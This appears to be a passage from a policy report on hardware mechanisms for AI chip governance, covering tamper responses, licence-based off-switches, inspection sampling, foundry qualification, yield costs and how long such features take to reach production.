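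A tamper response restricts only the chips that have it, which is its main weakness. In a companion study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) concede that enforcement in selected training centres adds little, because a state willing to break the rules openly could move its work to other chips. A promise about future AI development therefore requires the feature on nearly all powerful chips, or separate controls on the rest.

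Petrie argues that massive redundancy in the chip's logic can prevent large-scale unlocking, because an attacker has to bypass thousands of blocks on every chip. If the owner breaks the agreement, the authoriser stops issuing licences. With weekly licences, the owner then has about a week of normal use left.

If this works, a promise that chips will stop running needs no sensors or special packaging. The best objection is that a state could have thousands of experts look for a single design flaw that unlocks every block. Petrie treats an open attack by a state as an "ambitious" case, not the main one.

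An off-switch controls only whether a chip runs. An agreement that permits weather forecasting but bans large training runs needs a meter or guarantee processor to tell the two apart, and a chip would have one of these, not thousands. Petrie suggests that future licences could cover particular models or workloads, but has not designed such a system.

Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance, as in International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, which combine records of nuclear material with site visits, remote surveillance and environmental samples. Under Ansari's standard, attacking a chip should cost companies and well-funded non-state groups more than complying. States are more capable, so the aim is for any attack they make to leave evidence that inspectors can find.

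But tamper evidence does not deter a state that no longer minds being caught. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Ansari also lists hardware off-switches among the core mechanisms for a multilateral treaty. An off-switch is most needed after a state has stopped cooperating, when tamper evidence alone would not keep it working.

Inspectors may also miss tampering that happened before the chip left the factory. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection against compromised design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might help to design the enclosure and leave it vulnerable to a particular laser attack, in which case the chip's seal could still be intact.

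Other proposals would rely much less on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and that correcting a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. It suggests tamper-evident cameras as one defence against physical attacks. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes guards, access controls, wiring inspections and network taps that copy traffic. Seals, PUFs and signing keys would never be the only defence. This approach could work with ordinary accelerators, but only if the owner lets outsiders watch the site closely.

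### What a sample of 300 chips can show

Suppose that a state has registered 100,000 chips and altered 1% of them, and that tampering is always visible. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being untouched. The chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one altered chip is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The sample size needed depends heavily on the share of altered chips but hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so a sample of 300 would also be enough for a fleet of a million chips with 1% altered.

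| Altered chips among 100,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Random inspection is therefore well suited to the violation Petrie most wants to prevent, the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. It is nearly useless for protecting a secret model, because an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract it, as Aarne and Petrie note.

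Inspection can also be cheap. Even if inspectors destroyed every chip they examined, 300 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, or $90 for each chip in the fleet. Tamper-evident seals would add to this cost, but they don't need a mechanism that destroys the chip, so a false alarm would lead to an inspector's visit rather than the loss of an accelerator.

#### Imperfect seals

If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, the chance of finding one in a sample of 300 falls to 78%. Doubling the sample to 600 brings it back to 95%. If they recognise only one altered chip in ten, the chance with a sample of 300 is 26%, and they need a sample of about 3,000 to reach 95%.

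Larger samples help only if inspectors can catch some of the altered chips. A state that has found a way to open the seal without leaving a trace can use it on every chip. If there is a 50% chance that the state has such a method, and seals otherwise work perfectly, inspecting a sample of 300 chips has about a 48% chance of finding tampering. Inspecting all 100,000 chips would raise this only to 50%. Testing the seals against skilled attackers before the agreement starts may therefore help more than adding inspectors later.

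#### Hidden chips

An owner can also keep altered chips away from the inspectors. If 900 of the 1,000 altered chips are in a secret data centre, a sample of 300 from the remaining fleet has a 26% chance of including at least one of the other 100. If all 1,000 are hidden, the sample cannot include any of them.

Inspectors should therefore draw their sample from the register and ask to see those particular chips. The chance of asking for at least one of the 1,000 diverted chips is then 95% again, wherever they are. But the owner may say that a missing chip broke and was scrapped. If 3% of chips needed replacing each year, the owner could hide the 1,000 diverted chips among 3,000 genuine failures.

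Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make this excuse much less believable. They also propose that chips record when they are switched off, so that owners have to explain any gaps, and that cameras monitor installed clusters between visits.

None of this finds chips that were never registered, so someone also has to oversee the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail and comparing images of some of them with the approved design. Sampling at that rate would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, but less than a 10% chance for a batch of 100.

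The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) expressed the hope that secure hardware would remove the need for chip registries and even human inspections. Aarne and Petrie now think a registry would be unnecessary only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and always blocked violations, and if there were no concern about chips without the mechanism. They think these conditions are very unlikely to be met when governments first rely on the technology.

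#### When the risk of detection deters cheating

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. The penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but nearly four times as large if the chance is 26%.

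This rule is reasonable for a company facing a fine. It is less reassuring when a state expects cheating to bring a decisive military advantage, because there may be no penalty large enough to deter it. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made cheating less attractive without perfect verification. It is a poor example because it has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining.

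Detection also has to come in time. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days, and a run of that length would fit between two annual inspections. Inspectors might find the altered chips afterwards, but the model would already exist and the state could copy it. An agreement that has to prevent a single dangerous training run therefore needs continuous monitoring or hardware that stops the run.

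### Who may switch off a chip

Firmware licences and embedded off-switches both let an outside party stop chips that someone else owns. In August 2025, after China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, Nvidia said publicly that its GPUs have no kill switches and should not have any. The company argued that such switches would give hackers and hostile actors a weakness to exploit.

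The industry opposed the Chip Security Act even though it involved tracking without an off switch. According to Newsroom America, the draft would verify a chip's location through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip.

Countries that import chips have a further reason to object. Ansari expects many of them to reject a system that gives a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, lasting power over their computing. The IAEA is a weak precedent for such a system, because it works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a nuclear facility remotely. Ansari also notes that Petrie and colleagues think the original vision of fully automatic checks on the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of sovereignty.

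Sharing control of the licences would still leave treaty members able to shut down each other's chips. If all five members of a treaty had to sign every licence, any one of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing. With a rule of three signatures, three members could shut down the other two. Aarne and Petrie see some value in mutual vetoes, which could give a state that is behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But the leading state would have to accept that leverage before the system could start.

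A fixed set of rules that binds all users equally would give no one discretion over a particular owner's chips. But the parties would have to define those rules precisely enough for a processor to check, and agree on who may update them as AI changes. This is much harder than agreeing to issue a weekly licence.

A tamper response can avoid some of these objections. If it reacts only when someone breaks into the enclosure, no foreign government can trigger it by withholding a signature. The owner still has to trust that the design contains no hidden trigger, which Petrie and Aarne recognise could be used for sabotage. The logic-only off-switch is easier to manufacture than a tamper-responsive enclosure, but a state may be less willing to accept it.

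### The least protection for each kind of agreement

These minimums assume that the hardware left the factory without a backdoor.

| Agreement | Context | Least protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperative company reports its computing to a regulator | Minimally adversarial | A firmware or logic-only meter with signed reports |
| A company that might cheat makes the same reports | Covertly adversarial | The same meter with tamper evidence and occasional inspections |
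| A buyer promises not to resell exported chips | Covertly adversarial | Location checks in software, plus an off-switch if diverted chips must stop working |
| States report how they have used their chips | Covertly adversarial | Tamper-evident protection for the meter and its key, a chip register and random inspections |
| States allow continuous outside monitoring of their data centres | Covertly adversarial | No special protection on the accelerators, if guards, inspections and network taps cover the site |
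| States promise that their chips will stop if the agreement breaks down | Openly adversarial | A logic-only off-switch with thousands of blocks and no shared flaw, or a tamper-responsive package |
| States promise to limit what their chips compute in future | Openly adversarial | A guarantee processor in a tamper-responsive package that disables the chip |
| A developer promises that a model will run only on approved chips | Covertly or openly adversarial | A tamper response on every approved chip that erases the keys and the model before an attacker can read them |

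## Foundry qualification and the risk to yield

Before a governance feature goes into volume production, the companies that make the chip need evidence that the feature will last for years and won't spoil too many chips in the factory. They check its durability with qualification tests, which use heat, voltage and moisture to expose weaknesses early. These tests take place at three levels.

| Level | Who runs the tests | Governance features that need new tests |
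|---|---|---|
| Process | The foundry, on its own production line | Process-step features, such as MRAM or a copper wire in the back of the wafer |
| Custom block | The block's supplier, on test chips | OTP memory, analogue sensors, special PUF cells |
| Package | The chip designer and the packaging plant, on finished packages | Tamper meshes, lids and enclosures |

The table omits logic-only features because they inherit the process's qualification. *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018, revised 2022), from JEDEC, the chip industry's main standards body, is a common starting point for the tests. It groups products into families that share a fabrication process, design rules and similar circuits. A new family normally needs samples from three production lots, but a new design in a qualified family may need only one. An accelerator with an off-switch made of standard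 cells would belong to the same family as one without it, so its designer would run the same tests as for any new accelerator, including a few that every product must pass, such as resistance to static electricity.

A foundry that adds a new material or process step has to repeat qualification. JEDEC calls for requalification when a change could affect a product's quality or reliability, and expects data on wear-out when a foundry introduces a relevant new material. If the foundry added the step to its standard process, these requirements would apply to every product on the line, including those of customers who did not need the feature.

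Foundries can avoid this by offering a separate version of the process. TSMC qualified 28-nanometre RRAM for cars in 2024. That year, its third-generation RRAM for consumer products entered risk production, the early manufacturing before full volume. Customers who don't want RRAM can stay on the standard process, but the foundry then has another process to qualify and maintain.

Packages can also share a qualification, but only if they have the same construction and differ just in size and number of contacts. A tamper mesh between the chip and its cooler would change the construction. The JEDEC standard doesn't cover parts already mounted on a circuit board, so a company that enclosed a whole board or rack would need a different set of tests.

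### What 231 samples can show

The usual sample is 77 parts from each of three lots, or 231 in all, with no failures allowed. If 1% of all parts were weak enough to fail, the chance of drawing 231 good ones would be:

0.99²³¹ ≈ 9.8%

If no parts fail, the result shows with 90% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all parts would fail the test. The sample must come from nonconsecutive lots so that it includes some of the factory's normal variation.

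Accelerators are expensive to use as qualification samples. JEDEC lets a company test a third of the usual number of samples for a single component that is unique and expensive, but the smaller sample gives weaker evidence.

| Parts tested without a failure | Upper limit on the failure share, with 90% confidence | Value of the parts at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 2.9% | $2.3 million |
| 231 | 1.0% | $6.9 million |
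| 2,302 | 0.1% | $69 million |

Engineers can't reuse parts from a destructive test, so a full qualification programme needs several samples. This is a good reason to prove a custom block on a small, cheap test chip before putting it in an accelerator.

One of the main tests runs parts for 500 to 1,000 hours at 125 to 150 °C and at or above the maximum specified voltage (Averroes, *Ultimate Guide To Semiconductor Reliability Testing*). If 231 parts run for 1,000 hours without a failure, a formula from NASA (2023) gives, with 90% confidence, a failure rate of at most one per 100,000 hours under those conditions.

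Chips run cooler in normal use than in the test, so they fail more slowly. The activation energy measures how strongly heat speeds up a failure. It depends on the type of fault, but engineers often assume 0.7 electronvolts. On that assumption, 1,000 hours at 125 °C represent about nine years at 55 °C but only about two years at 75 °C, a plausible temperature for a busy accelerator. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at 75 °C, the test would not rule out about 470 failures a year.

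Tamper sensors complicate this test because they should flag a high voltage and a temperature of 125 °C as an attack. Engineers would need an override to silence the alarms during the test, and would have to disable that override permanently before the chip left the factory. They would also need a separate test for false alarms, with the sensors active under normal conditions.

None of these tests measures security. A memory block can keep its data for ten years at high temperature and still be easy to read with an electron microscope.

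### TSMC's grades for supplied blocks

TSMC calls its programme for checking suppliers' circuit blocks TSMC9000. McLellan (2014), in *Granite River Labs and TSMC Expand Agreement*, lists seven steps, each of which gives more confidence than the last:

1. A physical review checks that the layout obeys the foundry's rules and matches the intended circuit.
2. Manufacturing checks look for shapes that may not print well.
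3. A pre-silicon assessment reviews the design and the files that customers will use to build it into their chips.
4. A silicon assessment reviews the tape-out of a test chip and the measurements from it.
5. A split-lot assessment repeats the measurements on wafers that the foundry has deliberately made near the limits of normal variation.
6. TSMC's own test laboratory audits the results.
7. The block goes into volume production in customers' chips.

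The first three steps need no manufactured chip. For example, proteanTecs (2023) announced that its circuits for monitoring the connections between dies had passed the pre-silicon stage of TSMC9000. This meant TSMC had reviewed the design, but it was not evidence that the circuits worked in silicon. A regulator who required a "TSMC9000" block would therefore have to specify which step the block must have passed.

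TSMC says it does not guarantee that a block will work in a particular design or reach a particular yield, even if the block has been verified in silicon. It bases its assessments on the supplier's reports and data. Relying on the supplier is reasonable when the supplier and the customer both want the block to work, but a treaty member might worry that the supplier had hidden a weakness.

The physical qualification steps mainly apply to blocks with a fixed layout. In Synopsys's antifuse memory, for example, the memory array and its high-voltage supply come as a finished layout that needs new test silicon at each node, while the controller comes as hardware code.

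### How long antifuse memory took to qualify

eMemory's antifuse memory is the best-documented example of how long a custom block takes to qualify, because the company often announces both its tape-out plans and its qualifications. eMemory (2023) gave tape-out dates for N4P and for N5A, the automotive version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. eMemory (2024) announced the N4P qualification and scheduled the N3P tape-out for the first quarter of that year.

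| Node | Tape-out | Qualification announced | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4P | January 2023 | 25 January 2024 | About 12 months |
| N5A | Planned for April to June 2023 | 3 July 2024 | 12 to 15 months |
| N3P | Planned for January to March 2024 | 26 June 2025 | 15 to 18 months |

The last two intervals are approximate, because a tape-out can slip and a company may announce a qualification some time after the tests finish. In January 2024 eMemory expected to qualify the N5A version by the end of March, but it announced the qualification three months after that (eMemory, 2024).

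These were also favourable cases, because N4P and N5A are variants of the 5-nanometre process on which eMemory had already qualified a version in April 2023. Moving to 3 nanometres took longer, even though eMemory was founded in 2000 and specialises in this type of memory. A governance block from a new supplier, with no earlier version to build on, would probably take at least as long.

Blocks can also become available well after the process itself. eMemory (2021) announced that its security-enhanced memory had qualified on N6, and said it had already qualified on N7. But the N5 version qualified more than two and a half years after N5 entered high-volume production. In September 2025, eMemory was working on a version for N2P (eMemory, 2025), and it was still working on its 2-nanometre memory in mid-2026. By then, TSMC had received about 25 finished 2-nanometre chip designs, according to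 The Tribune's *Taiwan* (2026). Any of those that needed permanent memory had to use another type or supplier, or accept a block that had not yet qualified.

Some customers accept that risk. When eMemory announced the N3P qualification, several customers had already put the memory into their designs and were approaching mass production. They had avoided most of the wait, but a fault in the memory could have forced them to change their masks.

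Synopsys lists certified one-time programmable memory on N7, N6, N5 and N4P, and reports that no bits failed in a three-lot test on N5. This is a strong result, but whether it is sufficient depends on how many bits a governance feature needs. If the test used 231 parts with the smallest array, of 16,384 bits, it covered about 3.8 million bits, and the 90% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about one bit in 1.6 million. At that rate, a 256-bit key would almost never contain a bad bit. Petrie's variant with a permanent counter in every off-switch block needs 20 million cells per chip, of which about 12 would be bad at the same rate.

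### What extra area and extra steps do to yield

A chip can pass every qualification test and still be unprofitable because too few dies work. In the simplest model of yield, tiny defects land on the wafer at random and each one ruins the die it hits. The share of good dies is then:

Yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reported a density of 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's N5. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, or 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is:

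e^(−8.14 × 0.1) ≈ 44.3%

If Petrie's off-switch made the die 0.5% larger, the yield would fall to 44.1%, a relative loss of about 0.4%. The wafer would also fit about 0.5% fewer dies, so each wafer would produce about 0.9% fewer good dies in total. The loss could be smaller, because designers may be able to fit the blocks into unused gaps.

The model underestimates the yield of real accelerators. Nvidia designed the H100 with 144 compute units but sells it with at most 132 switched on, which means many dies with a defect in one unit are still usable.

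If a feature needed an extra process step that spoiled 2% of dies, that loss would be about five times the 0.4% yield loss from the larger die, and more than twice the total loss per wafer. If the general defect density fell by half as the process matured, the yield loss from the extra area would fall to 0.2%, but the loss from the extra step would stay at 2% until the foundry improved that step.

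A new memory layer could plausibly ruin 2% of dies. A leading-edge process has roughly 1,000 steps. If they contributed equally to the 0.1 defects per square centimetre, each would ruin about 0.08% of the H100's dies, and 25 more steps would ruin about 2%. Adding a layer with its own masks can easily take that many, since the foundry has to deposit, pattern, etch, clean and inspect it. New steps also tend to cause more defects than ones the foundry has refined for years.

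### Why foundries resist steps for one customer

Foundries generally try to remove process steps. Cutress attributes part of N5's good yield to a newer kind of lithography that replaced four steps with one, because each step is another chance to lose dies.

Foundries also improve a process by learning from everything they make on it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that TSMC considers production volume and product variety the main drivers of falling defect density. When many customers use a step, a fault in one product can reveal a problem that would have hurt the others. When only one customer uses it, the foundry can learn only from that customer's wafers, yet the step still takes up engineers and machines.

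A special step also makes capacity less flexible. If demand for the governed accelerator fell, the foundry could not simply switch the machines for that step to another product. TSMC has little reason to accept that inflexibility while its 2-nanometre process is in such demand. In May 2026, customers had more than 70 designs in development, in addition to the 25 finished ones.

The objection would be weaker if a law required the same feature on every AI accelerator, because several large customers would then share the added process step and the foundry would learn faster. But those customers would first have to agree on one design, and the foundry would still need a version of the process without the step for phones and other products.

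### Losses after packaging

A faulty die costs relatively little if the factory finds it before packaging. If the fault is found after packaging, working processor dies, the memory stacks and the interposer can be scrapped too. In the table, the processor dies for one package cost $1,000, and the memory, interposer and assembly cost another $5,000. Both figures are invented for illustration, and the table leaves out the cost of the feature itself.

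| Change | Loss | Extra cost per good package |
|---|---|---|
| Die is 0.5% larger | 0.9% of good dies per wafer | $9 |
| Process step spoils some dies | 2% of dies | $20 |
| Package feature spoils some finished packages | 2% of packages | $122 |

Lost sales could cost much more. If a company could sell every accelerator it made, losing 20,000 of a planned million would cost it $600 million in sales at $30,000 each.

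A 2% loss would also be large by the standards of current packaging. According to The Tribune, TSMC says its largest package in production yields more than 98%, while Intel's competing EMIB-T technology reportedly yields about 90%. If TSMC's package yielded 98% and a tamper-detecting lid spoiled another 2%, total losses would roughly double, to 4%.

Larger packages will make each failure more expensive. TSMC (2026) plans to produce a package in 2028 with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. One broken mesh connection could then mean scrapping all of these roughly 30 components.

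Designers can reduce this risk by testing the lid or mesh before attaching it, so that the factory scraps only a cheap part for most faults. A removable enclosure around a board is even safer, because the factory can replace it. A mesh bonded between the dies and the cooler carries the most risk, because removing it may destroy the package. The factory should also leave any destructive tamper response unarmed until final testing is complete.

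### Repairing a faulty security circuit

Like other large memories, Synopsys's antifuse memory has spare rows. Its error correction can handle one random error in each word, as well as a leaky cell or a cell that failed to burn. Repair in the field is important for write-once memory because writing to a cell to test it at the factory would use it up.

Ordinary error correction doesn't suit a write-once counter. The memory calculates check bits from the data, and as the count rises, some of these can change from 1 to 0, but a burned cell can't change back. The designer could instead use another Synopsys mode, which stores each bit in two cells. A central counter with 2,000 steps would then need 4,000 cells, only about 2% of eMemory's largest N3P array.

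Spare copies of the logic are less useful. The off-switch blocks cover about four square millimetres in total, so a defect would hit one of them on about 0.4% of dies. Giving every block a full spare would prevent most of those losses, but it would also enlarge the die by another 0.5% and so reduce the number of dies per wafer by about 0.5%. At this defect density, adding a full spare of any small circuit on a die of this size loses slightly more dies than it saves.

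A cheaper method is to use the spare compute units that accelerators already have. If each block controls logic inside one unit, the factory can switch off any unit whose block is faulty. This doesn't work for blocks on shared paths, such as the links to memory, because the whole chip needs those paths.

Repair must never let logic run without its check. If the factory could burn a fuse that made the chip ignore a faulty block, an attacker who learned to burn such fuses could make the chip ignore all 10,000 blocks. A safe repair fuse would switch off the logic together with its block, so burning more fuses could only make the chip less useful. If a design includes a spare licence check, the selection circuit must always keep one of the two checks active, and the factory should lock the choice before shipping.

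### Nvidia's Blackwell mask change

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators had a yield problem that emerged late and did not involve governance hardware. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed on 28 August, the company shipped samples to customers in the quarter that ended in July. It also changed the GPU's mask "to improve production yield". Nvidia planned to increase production in its fourth fiscal quarter, which began in late October, and expected to ship several billion dollars' worth of Blackwell products that quarter.

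Nvidia's gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in one quarter. The company attributed this mainly to provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material and a larger share of new products in its data-centre sales.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the earnings call that the chip had needed no functional changes, Quartz reported. In October, Huang called the problem a design flaw that lowered the yield of a working chip and said Nvidia was entirely to blame, according to TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault*.

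The case shows that an experienced designer can find an expensive yield problem after producing working samples, but not how likely a governance feature is to cause one. A few million gates of standard logic would add little to the risk on a chip with tens of billions of transistors, but a new layer or an untried package would add physical effects that the designer had never seen in production.

With a logic-only feature, the risk is instead a functional error. Chip designers often include hidden settings that can turn off a new circuit if it malfunctions, so they can still sell the chip. In an off-switch, such a setting would provide a way to bypass the licence, so the designer would have to leave it out. If the blocks then rejected valid licences, the designer might have to make new masks and scrap every chip already made. To reduce this risk, the designer could first ship a generation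 in which the blocks check licences and report errors but do not stop anything, then connect them to the controlled logic at the next tape-out.

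## How each class of feature changes the lead time

A governance feature's lead time depends on how long engineers need to build it and when the accelerator's schedule next has room for it. A chip company can release new firmware at almost any time, but new logic has to wait for one of the accelerator's few tape-outs.

### From first design work to volume sales

*Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors, puts the usual time and cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out alone. Manufacture and testing take most of another year, so the two ranges are hard to reconcile. Firmer dates are available for two recent accelerators.

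Nvidia said in January 2026 that development of Rubin, its generation after Blackwell, had begun three years earlier, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ‘Revolutionary’ Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*. Jensen Huang had announced in August 2025 that all six chips of the Rubin platform were in the fab, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*.

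The other is Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom for running AI models rather than training them. Its main die uses N3P. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes the chip's schedule and gives the tape-out date of Rubin's package.

| Milestone | Rubin | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | About January 2023 | Mid-2024, with the first hiring |
| Dies in the fab | By August 2025 | Not disclosed |
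| Package tape-out | October 2025 | November 2025 |
| First silicon in the designer's laboratory | Not disclosed | About May 2026 |
| Large-scale output | August to October 2026 | During 2027, mostly late in the year |

The date for Rubin's large-scale output is based on sales, because announcements of "full production" are a poor guide. Nvidia used the phrase in January 2026, but at the end of May it still described the platform as ramping into full production (NVIDIA, 2026). Shilov (2026) reports that Vera Rubin generated $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, which ended on 25 October.

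Much of the time after tape-out goes to preparing masks and processing wafers. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large inference chip, puts mask preparation at two to three months on leading nodes. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites 2021 industry figures of 14 to 20 weeks for wafer processing on advanced nodes. Together these steps take about five to seven and a half months. Jalapeño's six months from package tape-out to first silicon fall within that range.

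Engineers then spend months on bring-up (the first tests of new silicon) and qualification. A single 1,000-hour reliability test takes six weeks. Jalapeño had been through three months of bring-up by late August 2026, and a revised version was already in the fab.

### The last point at which each kind of change can be made

| Change | Last chance to make it | Governance features it could deliver |
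|---|---|---|
| Firmware | After sale | Licences and meters that use the chip's existing security functions |
| Metal masks only | Before the foundry adds the wiring, or in a revised version | A new wired-in public key, or connections to blocks already on the die |
| All masks | The chip's tape-out, or a revision that also changes the transistors | Modest additions, such as protection for existing performance counters |
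| Architecture | Early in the design of a new generation | Thousands of off-switch blocks, or a guarantee processor that all data must pass through |
| Package | Package tape-out, if the die already has the contacts it needs | Tamper meshes, special lids, chiplets |
| Process step | Before the designers commit to a version of the process | On-die flash or MRAM, copper wire in the back of the wafer |

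#### Firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a robust version six. In the best case, the chip maker could deploy it within 12 months, including on chips already sold. In 2021, Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, which was probably harder because the restrictions had to distinguish one workload from another.

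Owners also have to install the update. The paper suggests that governments could compel them to do so or make installation a condition of future chip purchases. Attestation would then confirm that the chip can no longer load older firmware.

Existing chips may also have little room to record used licences, perhaps tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly licences, or about eight years with monthly ones.

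#### Metal masks

Because the wiring goes on last, designers usually scatter unused gates across the die so they can fix a mistake later by changing only the wiring. The foundry can also hold back some wafers before the wiring stage, which saves the weeks it would take to make new transistors.

Spare gates can't replace planned off-switch blocks, because each block needs about 9,000 gates close together. But if the designer had already included blocks that only report errors, new metal masks alone could turn them into working off switches.

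#### Revised versions

Many chips get a second tape-out. Wang cites a 2024 survey in which 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% ran late. A design-software company sponsored the survey, and respondents reported their own results, but the figures suggest that a feature that misses the first tape-out can often be added in a later one.

That chance may not help much with a complex feature. A company revising a faulty chip wants to make as few changes as possible, because each one could introduce a new fault. Still, some revisions do more than fix errors. Jalapeño's second version improves performance per watt by about 25%. Its name, B0, suggests that the transistor masks changed too, since chip companies usually keep the letter when they change only the wiring.

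#### Packages and process steps

Package design can continue after the dies have gone to the fab, as Rubin's dates show, so designers have more time for a lid that works alone. If the lid triggers a response on the die, the die needs contacts and circuits for it, and designers have to settle those before tape-out.

Work on a new process step has to start earliest. MRAM is already qualified at 16 nanometres, but TSMC will probably still need about two years to bring it to 5 nanometres. If a similar step took two years and chip design could overlap with one of them, an accelerator that normally takes three years would take four.

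### Two schedules for the same chip

Suppose a company starts designing an accelerator on N3P in month 0. It plans tape-out for month 24, first silicon for month 30 and volume production for month 36. The 24 months to tape-out are at the short end of HotHardware's range, the six months from tape-out to first silicon match Jalapeño's, and the 12 months from tape-out to volume production are close to Rubin's.

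In the first schedule, the company adds a logic feature and stores its keys in antifuse memory already qualified on N3P. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design. A team of 20 would need six months to two years if the work divided evenly. The schedule uses the midpoint, 15 months.

In the second schedule, the memory block has never been made on N3P and the package contains a new tamper mesh. Designing the block takes an assumed 11 months. Qualifying it takes 16 months, which is within the 15 to 18 months that eMemory took on this node. Testing the new package takes an assumed four months longer than testing an ordinary one.

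| Task | Qualified block, ordinary package | Unqualified block, new package |
|---|---|---|
| Write and verify the logic | Months 0–15 | Months 0–15 |
| Design the memory block | None needed | Months 0–11 |
| Make and qualify a test chip | None needed | Months 11–27 |
| Develop the package | As for any new chip | Months 0–24, with mock-up dies |
| Tape out the accelerator | Month 24 | Month 24, or month 27 if the company waits for the block |
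| Receive first silicon | Month 30 | Month 30 or 33 |
| Test and qualify the product | Months 30–36 | Months 30–40 or 33–43 |
| Start volume production | Month 36 | Month 40 or 43 |

In the first schedule, the governance work runs alongside the rest of the design and finishes nine months before tape-out, so it could start as late as month 9 without delaying the product.

In the second, most of the extra work also runs in parallel. The block's qualification ends three months after month 24, so it delays tape-out by only those three months. But the new package's extra tests need finished packages with real dies inside, so they come at the end of the schedule and delay the product by their full four months. If the company waits for the block, the two delays add up to seven months.

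The company could avoid the three-month wait by taping out before the block qualifies, as some of eMemory's customers did. But if the block failed in month 27 and took three months to correct, the accelerator would tape out again in month 30. Another full qualification would last until month 46, ten months after the planned start of production. The company would also have to pay for new masks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) puts the cost of a mask set for TSMC's newer N2 node at more than $30 million.

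The company could remove much of the delay by starting the slow work before the chip. If the block's design began three months earlier, qualification would finish by tape-out. The company could test the mesh on dies from the previous generation, although a different die size or more heat would still require some new tests. The two schedules would then end within weeks of each other. But somebody has to pay for this preparation before any customer or law requires the feature.

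### Missing a generation

The logic feature causes no delay if the company decides on it by month 9. If the company decides in month 20, the logic is ready in month 35, so the company could either delay the chip by 11 months or leave the feature out. An accelerator designer would almost certainly leave it out, given that Rubin earned $20 billion in its first quarter of sales.

The feature would then go into the next generation. NVIDIA (2026) describes its releases as annual. At that pace, the next chip would be in month 8 of its design when the decision came, just early enough to include the feature. The feature would reach volume production 28 months after the decision. If the decision came two months later, the feature would miss that chip as well and have to go into the one after.

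Each year has a deadline for adding the feature without delaying a chip. In this model, a decision on that day leads to volume production after 36 − 9 = 27 months. A decision just after the deadline takes 12 months longer, or 39 months, even though the engineering still takes 15 months. A law covering all accelerators sold from a certain date would therefore need to give about 39 months' notice to avoid disrupting anyone's schedule.

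Some logic has to enter the design before month 9. If a guarantee processor sits in the path of all data, designers have to allow for it when they plan how data moves around the chip. If they had to start in month 0, volume production would come 36 to 48 months after the decision. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that Nvidia's major architectural changes take about three years, which is consistent with the lower figure.

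### Does AI-assisted design shorten the schedule?

AI has already helped shorten the work before tape-out. OpenAI (2026) reports that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out and that OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start with the first hiring. Both figures are well below the usual two to three years.

OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between hardware and software teams, and it doesn't say how much of the saving came from AI. Shan and colleagues report a more specific claim by OpenAI, that AI assistance reduced the area of the matrix engine by 10% and of another type of arithmetic unit by 8%.

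AI agents can now do much of this work alone. *Design Conductor* describes an agent that designed a simple processor able to run Linux. By May 2026 a newer version had designed a specialised inference accelerator in 80 hours. A licence-checking block takes less work to design than either, so writing its hardware code is unlikely to delay an accelerator.

Verification is a bigger problem, partly because it often accounts for over half of the spending on a chip. Wang cites two design-tool companies that report large gains here too. Synopsys claims that an AI workflow reached validated hardware code up to 50 times faster, and Cadence claims that a testing cycle fell from five weeks to less than a day. These are the companies' own figures for selected tasks.

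Wang also warns that an AI that misunderstands a requirement may write a faulty circuit and tests that the circuit passes. In an off-switch, this mistake could unlock every block on every chip. People or systems that did not write the code should therefore set its requirements and final tests.

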